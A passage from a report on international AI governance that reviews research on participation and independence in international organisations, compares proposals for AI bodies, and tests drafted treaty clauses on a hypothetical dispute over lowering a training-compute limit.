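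In the third experiment, ratings fell sharply when participants learned that civil society would be removed from the delegation from the following year, and rose substantially when they learned that it would be added. Bernauer and Gampfer conclude that their results favour involvement. The first and third experiments support that conclusion, but the second suggests that people hardly notice involvement unless somebody draws attention to a change. The safest lesson is that taking access away lowers ratings. Governments took access away when they closed the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention to civil society.

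Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, used a better sample, about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read a one-sentence description of the UN or the International Monetary Fund before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without a description.

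| What participants read about the organization | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the ranking is uncertain. All six descriptions raised confidence, which suggests that people care about both procedures and results. But the experiment doesn't show that they want outsiders to take part or experts to advise, because the sentence about democratic procedure mentioned public meetings and the one about technocratic procedure mentioned speed. People might like open meetings without wanting campaign groups to speak at them.

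None of these experiments tested whether people would object to an organization with binding powers. In *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi found that people's views depended on the quality of an organization's procedures and results, not on how much authority it had. If that holds for AI, public opinion need not be an obstacle to a binding organization that works well. Governments may still object, since its decisions would bind them.

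### Whether independent organizations work better

Performance, like trust, is a measure of an organization's strength. Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) measured it by combining ratings of 53 organizations made by the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. The governments rated whether the organizations achieved their goals, used money well and responded to the people they served.

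Lall also built an index of independence from member states, with up to one point for each of six features. Three are whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. The others are majority voting, donations from non-state sources, and income the organization earns itself. He scored every organization twice, once on its written rules and once on how it worked in practice, using a survey of the organizations' heads and their financial accounts.

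The scores for independence in practice and independence on paper often differed, with a correlation of 0.35. Each extra point of independence in practice was associated with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra point on paper was associated with a rise of 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Lall concludes that the main obstacle to good performance is governments using organizations for narrow national ends, and makes the same argument in a later book, *Making International Institutions Work*.

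Lall's data challenge part of the case against dilution. Governments lose some influence when staff control the agenda, but that kind of independence is associated with better results. Majority voting is only one of the six features, so the study does not isolate its effect. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because governments may interfere less with an organization that is already doing well.

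Lall compares two UN food organizations with similar memberships and about 4,000 staff each. The World Food Programme was among the ten best performers in his main ranking, and the Food and Agriculture Organization was among the five worst. But the World Food Programme delivers food to almost 100 million people a year, which is easier to count than the policy advice and standards that the Food and Agriculture Organization produces. An AI regulator would be closer to the Food and Agriculture Organization, since the accidents it prevented would also be hard to count.

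Lall argues that alliances with outside groups help protect an organization's independence, because charities, companies and other international bodies can lobby governments, publicize interference and provide money. He expects this protection only from partners that do substantial work with the organization, share its aims and have resources of their own. AI developers have plenty of resources, but they would not share the aim of limiting their own training runs, so his argument gives little reason to seek their money.

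Giving outsiders a formal role does not guarantee good performance either. Lall lists the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote, among the weak performers. He notes that ratification of most of its conventions had declined to less than 20 percent of members. One case is not enough to establish that those votes caused the weak performance, and governments decide whether to ratify.

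### Why the results disagree

Agné and colleagues asked organized groups about bodies they knew, Bernauer and Gampfer asked the public about hypothetical delegations, and Lall used the judgements of donor governments. A campaign group may want influence over a text, a citizen may want reassurance that somebody is watching, and a donor may want proof that its money bought vaccines, so the same reform could satisfy one and disappoint the others.

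Opinions also differ from behaviour. Someone who raises a confidence rating from 6 to 6.5 after reading one sentence may forget it by the next day. We can infer little from the rating about whether that person would support a government that obeyed an unpopular order to shut down a data centre. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, recall that scholars long assumed the public had little interest in foreign affairs unless it felt directly threatened. The fisheries figures record what governments did, but they don't cover participation.

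The hardest problem in measuring whether participation helps is that organizations do not open up at random. Suppose participation raises trust by one point on a ten-point scale, but only organizations in trouble try it, and they start two points behind the rest. A later survey would find the open organizations one point less trusted, even though participation had helped them. Participation could also look more useful than it is, because democratic governments may create organizations that are both more open and more trusted.

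Tallberg and colleagues' data better support the second possibility. Democratic membership strongly predicted access, but protests against an organization did not consistently predict it. Protests peaked around 2000, about ten years after access began to grow quickly. Some well-known organizations may have opened up to calm their critics, but this doesn't explain the general trend.

### Which findings carry over to AI

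None of this research covers a binding AI organization, but the fisheries findings are probably the most applicable. Like a fisheries commission, a council that sets limits on compute would repeatedly receive numerical advice, and following it would impose immediate costs on its members' industries for a later benefit. Its members would be similarly tempted to wait. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because many fishing states can opt out of a limit, which an AI treaty might not allow.

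Lall's finding about written rules and practice is also likely to apply to an AI organization, since it appeared across organizations with very different tasks. A treaty could give an AI secretariat the right to propose limits while powerful governments settled the proposals privately beforehand. Removing civil society could plausibly have the same effect in an AI organization, but Bernauer and Gampfer measured that effect immediately after participants heard the news, so it may fade. The ratings for public meetings apply least well, because an AI council would have to discuss some of its most important evidence in private.

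An AI organization could collect better evidence about itself from the start. If it published each recommendation next to the council's decision, with the dates of both, researchers could see within a few years how often the council followed its experts and how often it failed to act. They could learn more about participation if the organization randomly chose which draft rules received an extra public hearing, then compared those drafts with the rest on how much they changed and how well members complied.

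## Treaty clauses for an AI organization, tested on one decision

An organization can publish each expert recommendation beside the council's decision only if its treaty specifies who makes recommendations and who makes decisions. The best-known designs for international AI bodies are vague about this. They name the experts and list the groups that should take part, but mostly leave the voting rule for later.

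### Who advises, who is heard and who decides

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an intergovernmental organization that would begin as a place to debate AI policy and could regulate more as support grew. It argued that a body with binding power to make rules, settle disputes and enforce the results would suit AI better than looser cooperation.

More detailed designs followed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies, two of which bear on advice and authority. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess risks and opportunities, with a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. Ho and colleagues feared that this organization would set standards too slowly,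 and suggested that it work with faster expert bodies. They called it "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder", which leaves open whether only states would vote.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries could ban imports from uncertified countries if the products were made with AI, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Firms and national regulators would help write the standards. The board would include technical experts and civil society representatives alongside states with and without advanced AI industries.

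This organization would not need a treaty power to order states to comply, because the threat of losing trade would pressure them to do so. States would give up no formal authority, but a small exporting country would in practice have to follow standards set by a board it might not sit on. The states with the largest markets would decide how much a failed certification hurt. Trager and colleagues suggested reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, but did not choose a voting rule.

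Other papers left the same gap. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review published by the Institute for Law and AI, sorted 49 proposals into seven models, from building scientific consensus to sharing the benefits of AI. It listed the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) noted that few people had tried to draft concrete proposals, and offered its own treaty text.

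Recent work is more definite about who decides. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to limit training compute for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, but the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke gives the parties the final choice because some will worry about AI more than others, so any conditions they agree on should be neither too lax nor too strict. However, a government that wanted to end the limit could do so by refusing both the conditions and the extension.

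| Proposal | Who advises | Who is heard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A separate expert commission | Companies, charities and universities could take part | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues | Firms and national regulators | NGOs, unions and consumer groups, while states design the organization | A mixed board, with states enforcing its standards |
| Scher and colleagues | The organization's technical staff | Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt | The United States and China |
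| Finke | A new organization | AI companies could suggest conditions | The parties |

Since 2023, governments have done much more to build advisory bodies than decision-making ones. The UN's scientific panel resembles Ho and colleagues' commission, and their co-author Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the certification proposal, chairs the EU's scientific panel. He also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a UN-centred framework and lists staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax among its contributors.

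*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the main international instruments and finds only one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) concludes that many non-state groups take part in international work on AI, but states still make the decisive choices about the agenda, the negotiations and implementation.

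### Clauses on experts and their interests

The clauses below are short illustrations, and a real treaty would need definitions and exceptions. The example organization has 30 member states with one vote each in its council, a committee of 15 experts, and a limit on training compute set in a technical annex. The state-led version of each clause leaves more control with governments, and the participatory version gives more weight to experts or the public. All numbers and time limits are assumptions.

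| | State-led | Participatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Each member may nominate one expert. The council elects 15 of the nominees for renewable terms of three years. | After an open call, national academies of science jointly publish a list of 30 candidates. The council elects 15 of them for a single term of six years, with no more than two from any country. |
| Conflicts of interest | Experts shall declare their financial interests to the director-general in confidence. The director-general decides whether an expert may take part. Each member chooses its own delegates. | Nobody who has worked for an AI developer or owned shares in one during the past two years may serve as an expert or a delegate. The secretariat shall publish all declarations of interests. Developers shall answer the committee's requests for data within 14 days. |

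Governments would more readily trust a committee they had nominated, but an expert who wanted a second term would need to keep the council's favour. The participatory clause removes that pressure and moves much of the choice to the academies. Some countries have no strong academy, and some academies depend on their governments, so the list could favour rich countries and still include people with political ties.

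The two-year ban would exclude much of the expertise the committee needs. Ho and colleagues wanted experts who work at the cutting edge of AI, and several of those co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI themselves. The state-led clause would admit such people, but only the director-general would know what shares they owned. It would also let a government fill its delegation with company staff, as some governments do at the IMO.

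### Clauses on advice and overrides

| | State-led | Participatory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force of advice | If a majority of the council asks for advice on a compute limit, the committee shall report within 90 days. The council shall consider the advice before it decides. The advice binds no member. | The committee may propose a new compute limit at any time. The limit in its final report binds every member 60 days after publication, unless the council overrides it. |
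| Override and reasons | The council decides by consensus or, if it has not reached consensus after 30 days, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Twenty members form a quorum. If the council departs from the advice, it shall publish a summary of its reasons. A decision takes effect after 90 days, and does not bind a member that objects in writing before then. | The council may reject or amend the committee's limit by a majority of all members. Each member that votes to do so shall first publish its reasons and state whether it disputes the evidence. No member may opt out. |

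Under the state-led clauses, no government has to accept a limit it has rejected. But a council can avoid an unwelcome report by never asking for one, and members may end up with different obligations.

The participatory clauses apply the same limit to everyone, and the council cannot block it by failing to act. But they can bind states against the wishes of most governments that take a position. In the earlier council vote, 15 of the 30 members were opposed, one short of the majority needed to block the limit. A government might also have to explain its vote without revealing intelligence about a rival's AI programme, so its published explanation would probably be bland.

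### Clauses on consultation and emergencies

| | State-led | Participatory |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation and reply | The secretariat shall publish the committee's advice and accept written comments for 30 days. Within a further 14 days, it shall give the council a summary. | The committee shall publish a draft, accept comments for 45 days and hold a public hearing in that time. Within a further 30 days, it shall publish its final report and reply to the main points. Anyone who commented may complain within 14 days that the committee skipped a step. An independent reviewer shall decide within 21 days and may reopen the consultation once, for 30 days. |
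| Emergencies | If the director-general or a member reports an urgent danger, the council shall meet within seven days. It may set a temporary limit by consensus. The limit lapses after 30 days unless the council renews it by consensus. | The director-general may set a temporary limit that binds every member at once, after hearing three of the experts and publishing their advice. The council shall vote within 30 days on whether to end it, which takes a majority of all members. The limit lapses after 180 days in any case. |

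A state-led consultation takes 44 days and costs little to run, but an official can leave an awkward argument out of the summary without anyone outside noticing. A participatory one takes 75 days, or longer if someone files a complaint. A company could deliberately slow the process by filing a complaint or using an AI model to write thousands of comments. The committee could reply to each distinct argument just once, but it would still have to find those arguments among the comments.

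The emergency clauses carry opposite risks. Under the state-led clause, one government could block a temporary limit. It would have to attend the meeting if the council followed the World Trade Organization's practice, in which only members present can object, according to the South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). Under the participatory clause, one official could halt a company's training run within days. If the experts were wrong, the company might lose up to six months while its supporters looked for 16 votes.

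### A compute limit that stops working

Suppose the annex requires approval for any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. On 1 March 2030 the committee's experts warn that a new method trains equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A company could now stay just below the limit and build a model that would previously have needed almost 10²⁵ FLOP. The experts want to lower the limit to 10²³.

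The AI companies dispute the finding. They say the method cuts computation by a factor of only three, so a limit of about 3 × 10²³ would be enough. Civil society groups want 10²², to leave room for further improvements. The two major states where the largest developers are based object to any change. Of the other 28 members, 21 support the experts and seven abstain whenever the council votes.

Trager and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute when they warned that telling an international regulator about an advance that made training, say, ten times as efficient might reveal it to competitors and hostile governments. But a regulator can estimate how efficient a method is without learning how it works, by comparing the computation used to train a model with the model's test scores. The participatory clauses would require the companies to supply those figures within 14 days. Under the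 state-led clauses, the committee would have to ask for them and might get only the results the companies chose to share.

The table shows how the case proceeds under each set of clauses, counting 1 March as day 0. Each body takes the full time allowed, except that the director-general acts on day 3 and the council meets as soon as it receives the secretariat's summary.

| Date in 2030 | State-led | Participatory |
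|---|---|---|
| 1 March (day 0) | The director-general reports the experts' warning to the council | The committee publishes its warning and a draft limit of 10²³ |
| 4 March (day 3) | | After hearing three experts, the director-general sets a temporary limit of 10²³ |
| 8 March (day 7) | The council meets, the two major states block a temporary limit, and a majority asks for advice | |
| 3 April (day 33) | | Only two members vote to end the temporary limit |
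| 15 April (day 45) | | Comments close |
| 15 May (day 75) | | The committee publishes its replies and keeps 10²³ |
| 6 June (day 97) | The committee recommends 10²³, and comments open | |
| 19 June (day 110) | | The reviewer rejects a complaint from the companies |
| 6 July (day 127) | Comments close | |
| 14 July (day 135) | | The permanent limit takes effect for all 30 members |
| 20 July (day 141) | The council meets and fails to reach consensus | |
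| 19 August (day 171) | The council adopts the limit by 21 votes to two | |
| 17 November (day 261) | The limit takes effect for 28 members | |

Under the state-led clauses, a rule is binding from 17 November, but not on the two major states, which have objected in writing. If those states were the United States and China, the new limit would cover at most about a tenth of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to estimates in the UN panel's preliminary report. Under the participatory clauses, a temporary rule binds everyone from 4 March and a permanent one from 14 July. If the director-general had chosen not to act, companies could have kept using the old limit until July.

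These dates depend on the assumptions. For example, shortening the state-led objection period from 90 days to 30 would bring the rule forward to 18 September. The delay also weakens the limit. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²³ FLOP in November would achieve what would have taken about 2.2 times as much computation in March.

### Who could have stopped the limit

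Any single member could have blocked the temporary limit under the state-led clauses, and the two major states did. They could not block the permanent limit alone. With seven members abstaining, only 23 votes counted, and the limit needed 16 of them. The two states would have had to persuade six of its 21 supporters to vote against it, for a result of 15 to eight. Breaking the quorum would have required 11 members to stay away. But the two states had little reason to look for allies because they could opt out.

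Under the participatory clauses, the director-general could have declined to set a temporary limit, and most of the committee could have changed their minds after reading the comments. The reviewer could have delayed the permanent limit by reopening the consultation. Otherwise, 16 governments would have had to vote against the experts.

The two major states could still have left the organization. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, partly because a country outside the agreement could catch up by building a data centre in about that time. If the participatory treaty included such a clause, a state that gave notice on 4 March could leave on 4 July, ten days before the permanent limit took effect. It would have to cite an extraordinary event, and other members might not accept its explanation, just as many states have never recognized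 North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What record remains

After the state-led process, the public could read the committee's advice. The council would also have the secretariat's summary of the comments, a count of the votes and two written objections. Because the council followed the advice, it would not have to publish its reasons. The objecting states would not have to give theirs either, so nobody could tell whether they doubted the tenfold figure or wanted to protect their companies. The civil society groups would not learn why the council had rejected 10²².

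The participatory process would leave a much longer record, including the three experts' emergency advice, the committee's replies to the companies and the civil society groups, the reviewer's decision, and the published reasons of the two states that voted to end the temporary limit. If the method later turned out to save only a factor of three, researchers could find where the committee had misjudged the evidence. A company that had lost money could find the mistake too, and might use the record to sue a government that had enforced the limit. The experts might write more cautiously if they knew their advice could be used in a lawsuit.

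### Whether powerful states would sign

The main objection to the participatory version is that the states it most needs would reject it. A government with a large AI industry would see from the test case that it could lose every vote and still have to stop its companies within three days. Finke expects that even a narrower power, requiring a council of experts to approve any relaxation of a compute limit, would seem to states like a restriction on their sovereignty and make them less likely to join. Trager and colleagues warn that some powerful states may stay out unless they have more influence than others. If the two most important states stayed out, a treaty binding 28 others would achieve no more than the state-led version, and might achieve less, because those two would not attend the meetings.

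One reply is that states can start with the weaker treaty and add stronger provisions by protocol. They did this for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but required no emissions cuts, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. States also developed nuclear rules in stages, but through separate treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September 2025 MIRI draft, notes that states created the IAEA in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and the START arms control treaty in 1991. For AI, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate.

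The reply works well for provisions that place little burden on major states, such as publishing declarations of interests or answering comments, but less well for compute limits. Finke points out that AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer thinned, and would therefore put restrictions in the first agreement and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. A protocol also binds only the states that accept it, so the two major states in the test case could refuse to join it, just as they opted out of the limit.

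A protocol could still let the other members try stronger rules among themselves and show the major states how often the experts had been right. But if the original treaty required consensus to adopt a protocol, either major state could block it. To keep this option open, drafters would need a clause letting willing members adopt a protocol without the others' consent, and the major states would have to accept that clause at the start.
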